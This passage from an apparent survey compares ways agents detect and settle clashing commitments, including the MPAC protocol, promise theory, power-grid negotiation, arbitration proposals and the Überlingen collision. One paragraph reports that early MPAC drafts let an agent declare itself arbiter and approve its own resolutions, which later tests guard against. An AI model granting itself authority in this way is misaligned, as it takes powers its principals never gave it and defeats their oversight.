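In one demonstration, two agents built on Anthropic's model Claude worked on a small web application with deliberate faults in its five files. One agent, acting for a security engineer called Alice, chose to repair a fault in how login tokens expire, which meant editing two files. The other, acting for Bob, who was responsible for code quality, chose to remove duplicated code from the same two files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap. When the researchers' program asked each agent separately what to do, both answered that the security repair should go first.

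The coordinator then found a second problem when Bob's agent submitted changes based on the files as they had been before Alice's repair. Each submission carries a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents of the files it started from, and Bob's no longer matched the current files. The coordinator rejected the submission, and Bob's agent fetched the new files and redid the work. This check works even if nobody has declared a scope correctly, because it examines the shared files themselves. But it finds the clash only after the work is done, so it is less useful at the dock, where R and F could not unload the morning's pallets a second time.

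Another demonstration had three agents plan a five-day holiday for a father, a mother and a child. The father's agent planned camping for the second and third days, while the mother's planned a small hotel for the second. The coordinator reported the overlap, and the agents settled on the hotel for the second night and camping for the third. The same messages also worked for this quite different kind of resource. In both demonstrations the agents represented colleagues or relatives who had reasons to agree, so neither shows how the agents of rival firms would respond to a conflict report.

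Qian and colleagues also measured how much time the protocol saved. Three Claude agents reviewed a change to a program with three interacting modules. In the first arrangement, which the paper calls human-mediated, the agents worked one after another and discovered conflicts only when the work was done. In the second, they worked in parallel and used MPAC.

| | One after another | In parallel with MPAC |
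|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 131.76 seconds | 27.38 seconds |
| Time waiting for the model's answers, all agents | 63.11 seconds | 57.13 seconds |
| Coordination overhead, all agents | 68.65 seconds | 3.02 seconds |

Coordination overhead (the time agents spent waiting for one another, exchanging questions or redoing work) fell by 95.6%, while time spent waiting for the model's answers hardly changed. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents saved time by waiting less rather than reviewing less.

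Qian and colleagues caution that this was a single run of one task and present it only as evidence that a large saving is possible. The comparison also changed two things at once. Three agents working in parallel without any protocol would also have avoided waiting for one another, though they might have had more work to redo. The study did not test that version, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from announcing intents. It also did not measure how many clashes the coordinator found or missed, which would matter more to R and F than saving a minute or two.

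### Passing norms between linked activities

A coordinator that receives every announcement can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system stops. In *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) divide the record of announcements and norms among several places, developing an idea they first published in 2007. In their example, an online marketplace has separate activities for negotiation, contracts, payment and delivery, each with its own record of what agents have said and which norms apply. Rules called normative transitions add or remove norms in one record in response to what appears in others.

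One such rule applies when the negotiation record shows that a seller has accepted an offer and the payment record shows that the buyer has paid. It adds to the delivery record an obligation for the seller to deliver the goods. Other rules pass obligations along a supply chain. When a seller becomes obliged to deliver copper, one rule obliges a distributor to supply the seller, and another then obliges a manufacturer to supply the distributor. The manufacturer finds out what it has to supply without needing to see what the buyer and seller said to each other.

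Whenever a rule is about to add a norm, a program compares the new norm with those already in that activity's record. If unification shows that one norm requires an action another forbids, the program drops or narrows the prohibition. Suppose a norm in the delivery record forbids a warehouse from sending copper to a customer with unpaid bills. If a new sale then obliges the warehouse to send copper to that customer, the program will find the conflict as the obligation arrives, even if the agent that made the sale never saw the prohibition.

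This works only if a designer has written a rule that brings the two norms into the same record. If the ban were in a separate credit-control activity and no rule carried it to the delivery record, no program would compare the two norms. The method would also miss the clash at the dock, because it does not treat two obligations that compete for time as a conflict.

A designer could add a rule under which R's booking prohibits F from using the dock until eleven. The program would then have to check whether F could start at eleven and still finish by noon. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave such constraints, including a fuller treatment of deadlines, to future work.

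Their distributed system also still depends partly on a central authority. It extends AMELI and keeps that system's governors and scene managers. It adds programs called normative managers, which apply the transition rules, and designers can use one manager for all the rules or one for each. No single program has to hold every norm, which reduces the load on each machine and the damage if one fails. But all the programs belong to the same institution, so F would still have to trust that institution as a whole. Vasconcelos and colleagues analyse the correctness and speed of their method but report no experiment with it.

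### Following chains of delegated work

Agents can also discover problems through the people and programs they depend on. R may hire a haulier, who may hire a crew to unload the lorry. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a design based on such chains. When one agent delegates a task to another, they create a commitment that specifies the outcome, the condition that starts the work, the test for completion, the timing and the resources. The agent that accepts the task must do it and report any important change, while the agent that delegated it must keep watching and step in if something goes wrong.

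An agent that has accepted a task can delegate parts of it on similar terms, so the commitments form a graph. Each agent sees only the commitments it is party to, the links between those commitments and the messages addressed to it. In the tests, on average, only about a third of the possible links between agents carried messages.

Suppose R's haulier asks a crew for two hours at the dock, and F's haulier asks the same crew for an hour and a half. The crew's agent is a party to both commitments, so it can find that they do not fit. It can tell the hauliers, who can look for another crew or pass the warning to R and F. R would learn that its delivery was at risk without learning who else wanted the dock. But if the hauliers hired different crews, the two chains would have no agent in common. Each crew's agent would have one feasible job, and the crews would discover the clash when they both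 arrived.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how teams of agents cope when a tool or service fails, but did not test how well the agents find clashes of this sort. Each team in the main experiments had sixteen agents. For tasks that required tools, the researchers divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish alone. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes deliberate failures, their teams scored 72.8 out of 100 using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organising a team. With the much smaller model Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3.

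With GPT-5.4, the agents reported every failure they met and changed course after 99.0% of them. Of these changes, 67.0% overcame or worked around the failure. AgentVerse, the strongest alternative on this benchmark, scored about 96% for both reporting failures and changing course, but only 40.6% of its changes worked. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each method met a different set of failures.

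Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 without an explicit duty on the delegating agent to keep watching, to 60.8 without the links showing which commitments support which others, and to 50.4 without an explicit duty on the agent that had accepted the task. So at least within a team, it seems to help if a warning reaches an agent with a duty to act on it.

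But the agents in these experiments all worked on the same task and had no reason to hide a failure. A crew that wanted to be paid by both hauliers might accept both jobs and say nothing until ten o'clock. The design requires the crew's agent to report the problem, but R and F cannot check that it does because they cannot see its other commitments.

### Promising only one's own behaviour

The methods so far try to bring two agents' commitments together. Mark Burgess's promise theory instead restricts what an agent may promise, so that any contradiction should lie within one agent's own promises. In *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation* (2005), Burgess considered computer networks with no common administrator and assumed that no agent can force another to change its behaviour or even accept information. His *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*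 (2026) extends the discussion to people and language-model agents, and gives the basic rule as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

An agent knows all its own promises, so it can check them for clashes without asking anyone. In the 2005 paper, a promise is a link from one agent to another, labelled with the behaviour promised. Burgess calls a promise broken if the same agent has also made a different promise to the same recipient. This use of "broken" is unusual because it refers to inconsistent promises, not to a failure to carry them out.

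In one of his examples, an administrator makes a directory of files writable but one file inside it read-only. The result may depend on the order in which the computer applies the two rules. If each file makes its own promises, the problem appears as one file making two incompatible promises.

The definition is too broad because it counts some compatible promises as broken. Under the definition, a server that promised the same client an answer within 10 milliseconds and also within 5 would have broken both promises, although it could keep both by answering in 4. Burgess leaves it to a person to decide which promise is redundant. The definition is also too narrow because it compares only promises to the same recipient. Taken literally, it would not cover R's promises of 24 pallets each to three different customers. The 2026 paper comes closer to this case by pointing out that agents have finite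 resources and may promise too much, for example by promising parking for 20 cars with only 10 spaces.

R and F can each promise to send a lorry to the dock and unload it, but neither can promise that the bay will be free, and no one has made promises on the dock's behalf. Each agent's own promises are consistent, so an agent that checks only its own record won't find the clash over the dock.

Burgess suggests in the 2005 paper that a reader could invent intermediate agents to represent shared resources. Suppose an agent, D, manages the dock and has three hours to promise between nine and noon. R asks for two hours and F for an hour and a half. If D agrees to both, it has promised three and a half hours and can see the mistake in its own record. If D checks first, it can promise R nine to eleven and tell F that only one hour is left. Burgess notes that sharing by time can resolve some cases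 of over-promising, since 20 cars can use 10 spaces if they come at different times. It cannot resolve this one because the two jobs together need more than the three hours available.

D needs to know only how long each agent wants the dock and when. R and F do not have to reveal their customers, or even learn of each other's existence. In return, F has to treat its own promise as dependent on D's. Burgess illustrates such a dependency with a web server that needs data from a database, and he requires three promises:

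- The database promises to send the data to the web server.
- The web server promises the database that it will use the data.
- The web server promises its client a service on condition that the other two promises are in place.

In F's case, D would promise an hour and a half, F would promise to use it, and F would promise its customer 30 pallets on that condition. If D's promise is missing, F can see from its own records that its promise to the customer is unsupported. The merchant who promised next-day delivery while relying on a slower carrier could have found the gap the same way.

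This depends on somebody creating D and on every lorry booking through it. At an unattended bay, no agent's promises would add up to more than three hours. Burgess also recognises that an agent may over-promise deliberately. R and F could not check whether D had done so, because they could not see its other promises.

Burgess calculates that a supplier that wants full assurance through a chain of intermediaries needs a number of promises that grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the promises. Even then, the supplier could not tell whether the first intermediary had distorted what the second one promised, unless the second also made its promise directly to the supplier. Burgess observes that people often choose to trust the chain instead. Neither paper reports an experiment, so the evidence for the approach is its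 reasoning and the use of autonomous agents in CFEngine, the computer management software from which the theory grew.

### When a coordinator becomes a governor

A coordinator that only receives messages and puts them in order has one of a governor's three powers. It can see the agents' commitments, but only those they announce. In Singh's example, where the jam seller's cancellation crossed with the buyer's payment, a coordinator could at least give both sides the same answer about which came first.

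But putting messages in order can also decide a clash. If R and F had agreed that the first to announce would get the dock, and their announcements arrived at almost the same moment, the coordinator's ordering would determine which of them got it. Similarly, Bob's agent had to redo its work because the coordinator had already accepted Alice's change.

Even without formal power to decide, the coordinator can also affect the outcome by choosing what to report and when. If it delayed the conflict report until half past nine, R would already have unloaded 10 pallets, and F would have less to bargain over.

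MPAC's coordinator has more power than this. It grants roles to the agents, rejects changes to frozen resources and, in one of the protocol's two modes, must authorise each action before an agent performs it. In that mode it resembles AMELI, which can block a message before it reaches other agents. In the other mode the agents notify the coordinator after they act, so it may detect a clash only after the clash has caused damage.

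The coordinator is still not a full governor, because agents choose to join a session and can leave it. It can also enforce a refusal only where changes to the shared resource must go through it. A code repository can be set up to work this way. At the dock, the coordinator could refuse R's booking for ten o'clock, but it could not stop R's driver from unloading unless it also controlled the gate.

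Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator may crash but will not deceive anyone. If it crashes, the agents must stop changing anything shared until it recovers, so whoever runs the coordinator can halt them all. If the retailer ran it, F would be relying on R's own principal to warn it about clashes with R. The protocol keeps a log that lets each principal check afterwards who did what and on what information. R and F could also compare their own copies of what they had announced and discover an overlap that the coordinator had failed to report, but by then the morning's deliveries would be over.

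## Deciding who settles a clash

Suppose the coordinator's report reaches R and F at nine o'clock, and both accept that ten pallets will be late. Each would prefer the other's pallets to be late. R can announce that it will keep the dock until eleven, and F can announce that it will take over at ten, but neither announcement binds the other agent, so they first have to establish whose decision counts.

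If the dock belonged to a port with a guard at the gate, the port would be a governor, because it could choose one lorry and keep the other out whatever the two firms thought. R and F could instead agree to accept the ruling of an arbiter, such as a dispatcher they both trust, or they could work out an answer between themselves.

| | Governor | Arbiter | The agents themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the facts | The governor sees whatever passes through it | The arbiter sees what the parties submit | Each agent sees its own side and what the other discloses |
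| Whose authority decides | The governor's own | The authority that the parties gave the arbiter | Both agents', by consent |
| Who can refuse | Nobody under the governor | Either party, until it agrees to arbitration | Either agent, until it accepts a deal |
| What it costs | Building and running the system, and a loss of privacy and independence | Fees, delay and the work of agreeing on an arbiter beforehand | Messages and time, which grow with the number of agents |
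| What happens when it fails | Everyone waits, or everyone follows the same mistake | No ruling comes, or the loser ignores it | Deadlock, in which each side holds to its own commitment and neither gets what it wanted |

Deciding a clash and enforcing the decision are separate jobs, so the arrangements can be mixed. AMELI does both, whereas the dispatcher can rule that F goes at ten but has no way to make R leave the bay.

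### A supervisor that decides or only notifies

*Autonomous Agents Coordination* (Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli, 2018) describes a 2011 system in which the same program can either decide a clash or leave it to the agents. Each agent has private goals and makes its own plan using constraint logic programming. The agents communicate through Linda, a shared noticeboard that programs can post to and read from.

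At each time step, every agent sends a supervisor program the next action in its plan and the changes that action would make. The supervisor checks for actions that would give the same part of the shared world two different values, as when two opposing footballers try to move into the same square. It then carries out the actions that can go ahead and sends each agent the result. An agent whose action did not go ahead may try again later, make a new plan or give up its goal.

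The supervisor begins by removing the actions of lower-priority agents. If the remaining actions still clash, it can proceed in one of two ways:

- As a referee, it picks one action at random or calculates a set of compatible actions that is as large as possible. The agents have no say.
- As a notifier, it tells the agents that their actions are incompatible and waits for them to resolve the matter.

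For the notifier, each agent's designer lists in advance what the agent may do in a conflict. The agent may give way, perhaps on condition that another agent guarantees something in return, or wait a set number of steps and try again. The agents take turns trying the options on their lists until the remaining actions are compatible. An agent that runs out of options loses its action. Because the lists are finite, the procedure always ends.

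In one example, agents a, b and c try to set the same variable to 1, 2 and 3. Agent c has lower priority, so the supervisor removes its action. If the supervisor then acts as referee and picks a, the variable becomes 1. If it only notifies the agents, a follows its instruction to try again two steps later and b follows its own to give up. Dovier and colleagues conclude that neither acts, which assumes that both respond at the same time. Under the turn-taking procedure described above, a would withdraw first, and b would then have no rival and set the variable to 2. The same agents with the same instructions can therefore produce three different results, depending on who decides and in what order the agents respond.

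Similarly, if R and F both answered the conflict report by offering to come back after lunch, the bay at the dock would stand empty all morning.

Even as a notifier, the supervisor can still enforce its decisions, because no action takes effect until the supervisor carries it out, and R and F have no equivalent. The priorities would also cause trouble between rival firms, because each agent's own description states its priority, and an agent that states none gets the highest. This is convenient if one team writes all the descriptions, but R and F would both claim the highest priority.

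Dovier and colleagues expect a referee to make it easier to find plans that are good overall, but warn that it could become a bottleneck because all the conflicting agents have to wait for it. They left evaluating the system's performance to future work, so their paper doesn't show which arrangement gives better results.

### Negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure on a power grid

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, compared several arrangements. They simulated a local electricity network with two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar units. Two agents, both built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, proposed settings for the same devices. The cost agent tried to supply electricity cheaply, while the resilience agent tried to save fuel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies.

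The researchers chose the nineteenth hour of a simulated day, when the agents disagreed about both the generators and the batteries. Grid electricity was expensive, so the cost agent proposed drawing 600 kilowatts from the generators and 337.5 from the batteries. The resilience agent proposed turning the generators off and charging the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. A halfway compromise would run the generators at 300 kilowatts and leave the batteries idle.

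The agents tried to settle this in three ways, with 20 trials of each:

- In bilateral negotiation, they exchanged offers directly.
- In structured mediation, a third language-model agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises, giving more weight to an agent that had been flexible.
- In the fixed procedure, an ordinary program calculated the compromises by formula.

The formula is a weighted average. If xᵢ,ₖ is the list of settings that agent i proposes in round k, and wᵢ,ₖ is that agent's weight, the compromise is:

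cₖ = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ xᵢ,ₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ

Both agents start with a weight of 1. From then on, an agent's weight is the distance between its original proposal and the last compromise, divided by the distance between its current proposal and that compromise:

wᵢ,ₖ = distance(xᵢ,₀, cₖ₋₁) / distance(xᵢ,ₖ, cₖ₋₁)

An agent that has halved its distance from the compromise therefore has a weight of 2. The added weight lets it concede something it cares about less to gain something it cares about more. Suppose the cost agent accepts the halfway figure of 300 kilowatts for the generators but does not move on the batteries, and the resilience agent does not move at all. The cost agent's weight rises to about 1.33. In the next compromise, the generators drop to about 171 kilowatts, and the batteries, previously idle, supply about 48. The cost agent has gained some battery power by conceding on diesel.

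The agents did not have to reveal their goals to each other. Each had a private tool that calculated its ideal settings and another that found the least harmful way to move a chosen distance towards the compromise. Under its instructions, the cost agent would "not be considered in the future" if the agents did not agree within ten rounds, so it had a reason to compromise that two independent firms might lack.

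Poudel and colleagues scored each outcome between 0, the worst for an agent, and 1, the best. They compared the averages with the halfway settings:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods did better than splitting the difference, though mediation barely helped the cost agent. Bilateral negotiation beat the fixed procedure for both agents and came closest to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither agent can do better unless the other does worse.

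However, Poudel and colleagues concluded that adding structure to bilateral negotiation made the results steadier from trial to trial and fairer, meaning that the two agents' losses were more equal, but less efficient. The averages do not show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two agents is 0.07 for both bilateral negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 for mediation. Unfair trials can cancel out in an average if some favour one agent and some the other, but the paper gives no figures for the spread, so it is hard to tell how large the difference in fairness was.

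In the one trial described for each method, the agents agreed after five rounds when they negotiated directly and after nine with the mediator. Under the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after ten rounds because the resilience agent would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The program then imposed its last compromise. So a procedure that starts by helping the agents agree can end with the program acting as arbiter. This prevents a deadlock, but an agent may get settings it has refused.

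The study covers one hour, one pair of goals and one language model, with invented data for demand, sunshine and prices. The three methods produced similar average settings, and Poudel and colleagues think the agents' goals strongly influenced the outcome. The conflict was also easier to compromise on than the one at the dock, because a battery can supply 48 kilowatts instead of 337.5, but two lorries cannot each occupy half the bay. The simulated network would apply whatever settings resulted, so neither agent could accept a compromise and then ignore it.

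### Who may resolve a conflict under MPAC

In MPAC, the coordinator checks who has the right to resolve each conflict. Before anyone escalates the conflict, only an owner or a designated arbiter may resolve it. If the agents cannot settle it, one of them can escalate it to a named party. From then on, only that party or an arbiter may resolve it.

Each resolution records who made it and whether the conflict had been escalated. The coordinator rejects a resolution from anyone not authorised to make it at that stage. In one demonstration by Qian and colleagues, two agents disputed an overlap and one escalated it. A third agent, also built on Claude and instructed to act as a judge, then issued a binding decision. The protocol also requires a way to refer certain kinds of conflict to a human.

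An agent cannot appoint itself arbiter. When it joins a session, it can request roles, but the coordinator grants only those that the session's role policy allows. If there is no policy, every agent becomes an ordinary contributor. Qian and colleagues added this check because early drafts let an agent declare itself arbiter and approve its own resolutions. They now test for this and for other ways of getting round the rules, such as sending a resolution without the right to do so.

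The check enforces the policy, so whoever writes the policy decides who has authority. If the retailer set up the session and named its own dispatcher as arbiter, the coordinator would correctly enforce a policy that F had good reason to reject. R and F would therefore have to agree on the policy before joining. They should also settle whether one owner may resolve a conflict over the other's objection, because otherwise R could award itself the dock before F escalated anything.

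The rules also allow more than one party to resolve an escalated conflict. Under MPAC, a single coordinator receives both rulings and puts them in order. Without one, each side may obey a different authority.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was directing both aircraft. Both also carried TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, advises them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

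Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives these times, in UTC:

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
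| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot had pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody on board said that TCAS should take priority.

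The controller did not know that TCAS had advised the Tupolev to climb, because the equipment did not send its advice to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report, part of which coincided with a call from the Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an automatic warning about two minutes before the collision, but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

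The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing descended. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, so the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. His instruction came too late to restore the required distance between them, but it would still have prevented a collision. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

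The controller resembled a governor, while the two TCAS units were more like agents settling a clash between themselves. Having both was meant to make flying safer, since one could act if the other failed. But they could give contradictory instructions, and the crews had no clear common rule for which to follow. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the rules differently.

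In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow TCAS, even if a controller told them to do the opposite, unless following it was too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that the rules should be uniform and that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to TCAS advice. ICAO now agrees that TCAS advice takes priority over a controller's instructions, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a website for pilots.

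This order of priority makes sense because TCAS gives the two crews advice that works only as a pair, so a crew that departs from its own advice makes the other crew's dangerous. A controller's instruction to one aircraft has no matching instruction in the other cockpit. But everyone also has to know the order beforehand, since the crews had 36 seconds between the first advice to climb or descend and the collision.

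R and F's contract might name a dispatcher as arbiter, while the dock also runs a booking service. If the dispatcher gives the ten o'clock slot to F and the booking service gives it to R, each agent can point to a decision in its favour, and both lorries will claim the bay. The firms can prevent this by stating in the contract which decision prevails.

### Arbitration for AI agents in 2026

Businesses already use private arbitration to settle disputes without a court. Several organisations were adapting it to AI in 2026, though not all of them to disputes between agents. In *ADRP*, Stone (2026), who works for the company SwarmSync.AI, proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for purchases that one agent makes from another. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and not a standard itself. It is due to expire on 27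 October 2026 unless renewed.

Under the protocol, the arbiter's authority comes from an agreement that each principal signs before deploying its agent. The agreement names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. Stone intends it to count as a written arbitration agreement under the US Federal Arbitration Act, so that courts would recognise it without new law. The payment stays on hold until the dispute ends, so the losing side cannot keep the money by ignoring the ruling.

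An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal, or someone the principal has authorised, can file a dispute. Whoever files pays a fee of 10% of the transaction, within set limits. Software resolves questions that it can answer from the records, such as whether an agent exceeded its written authority. Arbitrators handle disagreements about whether the work met the buyer's requirements.

A panel of AI arbitrators normally has four hours to decide a dispute over a transaction of up to $1,000. Human arbitrators handle larger transactions and have 24 hours. If they miss the deadline, the buyer gets a refund. In Stone's example, an agent instructed to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland" books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The arbitrator finds the instruction ambiguous and awards $175 to the buyer and $75 to the seller.

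SwarmSync would choose who belongs to the first pool of arbitrators, so principals would have to trust the company to choose fairly. Stone proposes drawing the arbitrators for each case at random from the pool, but he acknowledges that someone might gain control of the pool. He also recommends getting a legal opinion before relying on the agreement to keep a case out of court.

The protocol would not help R and F this morning. Neither has bought anything from the other, so there is no transaction for an arbitrator to examine. Even if there were, a ruling that took four hours would arrive after the three-hour window had closed. The protocol could be more useful later, if one of their customers bought the delivery through an agent and then demanded a refund.

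The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI Arbitrator, but it handles disputes between people or companies. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026) describes its initial scope as two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Both parties must explicitly opt in. The AI drafts a decision and a human arbitrator reviews it. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* set out the powers of the association, the AI and the human arbitrator. As in Stone's proposal, the AI gets its authority from the parties' consent, not from its skill at reasoning.

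Without such consent, a serious dispute may end up in court. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They argue that courts will apply legal doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument shows why firms may want to agree on an arbiter before their agents deal with each other, since after a dispute starts, the side that expects to lose has less reason to accept one.

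### Choosing an arrangement

The time available rules out some choices. At Überlingen the crews had seconds, so they needed a decision they could follow without discussion. R and F have about an hour, because R can unload until ten no matter who wins the next slot. That is long enough for the agents to exchange offers or for a dispatcher to answer a message, but not for a panel to hear evidence.

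A governor is most useful where one mistake could cause serious harm and a single gate already controls access to the resource. It is harder to justify where the agents would have to reveal confidential business to it, or where one of the parties would run it. An arbiter needs fewer facts and less power than a governor, but both principals have to accept it beforehand and have some reason to obey its ruling.

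Direct negotiation works well when agents have information they would rather not share with a third party, or when each side can give up something it values less. The power-grid results suggest that negotiation can find better deals than a formula, but that its outcomes are less predictable. Depending on everyone's consent becomes riskier when there are many agents or when one of them gains from delay.

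The agents need to know what happens if their chosen method fails. MPAC's freeze is a reasonable default for a shared file, because leaving the file unchanged for an hour does little harm, but not for the dock. R and F could instead agree to negotiate until half past nine and then ask the dispatcher, who would have until ten to rule. If the dispatcher didn't rule by then, the earlier booking would keep the bay.

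## Settling a clash by priority rules

If R and F have not agreed by half past nine, the dispatcher has to choose between them before ten, and both firms will want a reason for the choice. A priority rule, which determines which of two clashing commitments or norms gives way, would provide one. R and F could also apply such a rule themselves, without the dispatcher, as long as they both used the same one.

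### Three rules from law

Lawyers use three priority rules when laws contradict each other:

- The higher source prevails (*lex superior*). A national statute overrides a port's by-law.
- The later norm prevails (*lex posterior*). If a port sets a speed limit of 20 miles an hour and a year later sets one of 10, drivers have to keep to 10.
- The more specific norm prevails (*lex specialis*). Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, takes an example from the philosopher John Horty: you should not eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you should.

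These rules work best within a single legal system, where the later norm prevails because the body that made the earlier one is entitled to change it. But a promise to one person does not cancel an earlier promise to another. Someone who promises a bicycle to Ann on Monday and to Ben on Tuesday is still bound by the promise to Ann.

Priority rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a port allows fish lorries onto the quay at four in the morning, and two years later bans all lorries from the quay at night. A rule that favours the later norm keeps the fish lorries out, while a rule that favours the more specific norm lets them in. Under a traditional legal maxim, a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one, so the fish lorries would still be allowed. But this maxim is another priority rule, and it settles the conflict only for people who accept it.

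### Narrowing one of the norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the first two rules into policies for a program that resolves conflicts by curtailment. The program takes two conflicting norms and a policy that specifies which one to narrow, then narrows that norm to remove the overlap it found through unification.

The surveyor from the earlier example has to inspect every position from 10 to 50 along the dock, and a safety rule forbids anyone to inspect positions 40 to 80. If the policy protects the surveyor's duty, the program narrows the ban as follows:

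1. It lists the limits of the duty. The agent is the surveyor, the position is at least 10, and the position is at most 50.
2. It makes three copies of the ban and adds the opposite of one limit to each. The copies now cover everyone except the surveyor, positions below 10, and positions above 50.
3. It discards the copy for positions below 10, because the ban never applied there.
4. It replaces the original ban with the two remaining copies.

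Nobody may now inspect positions 51 to 80, and only the surveyor may inspect positions 40 to 50. If the policy had protected the ban, the program would have cut the surveyor's duty to positions 10 to 39. Both results are consistent, but in the second nobody inspects positions 40 to 50. The program has no information about whether leaving those positions uninspected matters more than the danger, so the choice depends on the policy alone.

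The program applies the later-norm rule by comparing the dates the norms were introduced, and the higher-source rule by comparing the ranks of the authorities behind them, such as a commander and a lieutenant. If no policy covers a conflict, the program narrows the norm it is adding and leaves the existing one intact, which is the reverse of the later-norm rule.

The program also has to undo its changes when a norm is withdrawn. If the port lifted the safety rule, the surveyor's duty would have to return to its full length. The program keeps a history so that it can go back to the point before the safety rule and add all the later norms again.

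This can become slow, because each conflict may split a norm into several pieces. In the worst case, a new norm that clashed with ten existing norms, each with three limits, could break into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, pieces. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

They demonstrated the method on the rescue of the stranded aid workers. The program can add an exception to the ban on flying, so that the commander may send a helicopter to that one area. This makes the rules consistent but doesn't make the weather any less dangerous. The program can also add an exception to the ban on sharing intelligence, so that the partner's helicopters can go instead. The team still has to decide which exception it prefers.

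Curtailment has a similar limit at the dock. R's program could reduce the promise in its records from 40 pallets to 30, but R would still owe its customer 40.

### Keeping the commitments that nothing outranks

Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, in *Coco*, leave the general rules unchanged and wait until particular commitments clash. In their example, Bob is the guardian of a child, Alice, and works for Steve. If Alice falls ill, Bob is committed to taking her to Carol, her paediatrician, but he is also committed to being at work during working hours.

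Coco's input is a snapshot of the situation. The snapshot contains the general commitments, the current facts, background knowledge (for example, that nobody can be in two places at once) and dominance rules, which the designer writes to show which commitments outrank which.

The program first finds the commitments whose conditions have been met. Alice falls ill at hour 10, which gives Bob until hour 13 to get her to Carol, and his working hours begin at 11. The program finds that he cannot do both at 11. A dominance rule puts the care of a child above work, so the program marks Bob's work commitment to Steve as dominated. It then outputs a set of compatible commitments that no conflicting commitment dominates. The set is maximal, meaning that adding another undominated commitment would create a conflict.

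If Bob takes Alice to Carol, he complies with the set as a whole even though he misses work. If he goes to work instead, he keeps his commitment to Steve but violates the one to Alice at hour 13.

A third commitment can change the result. Suppose Bob's wife, Amy, has the day off. Under a second dominance rule, an available guardian's commitment outranks an unavailable one's, so Amy's commitment dominates Bob's duty to Alice. Bob's job no longer conflicts with any commitment still in force, so he goes to work. A program that applied only "child before job" would have kept him at home.

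Coco uses answer-set programming, in which a solver finds every set of conclusions consistent with the rules. If no rule ranks Bob's commitment to Alice against his commitment to his job, Coco returns more than one answer. Bob is at the doctor's in one and at work in another, so the designer can see that a rule is missing. Ajmeri and colleagues prove that the answer is unique only if the dominance rules settle the clashes that have arisen.

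However, Coco compares the two outcomes at a single moment. If Bob had to work only from 11 to 12, he could finish his shift and still reach Carol by 13, but Coco would report a conflict at 11 and excuse him from work. Ajmeri and colleagues support their method with proofs and versions of this story, but report no trial on a real set of commitments.

### Working out what a speaker wants now

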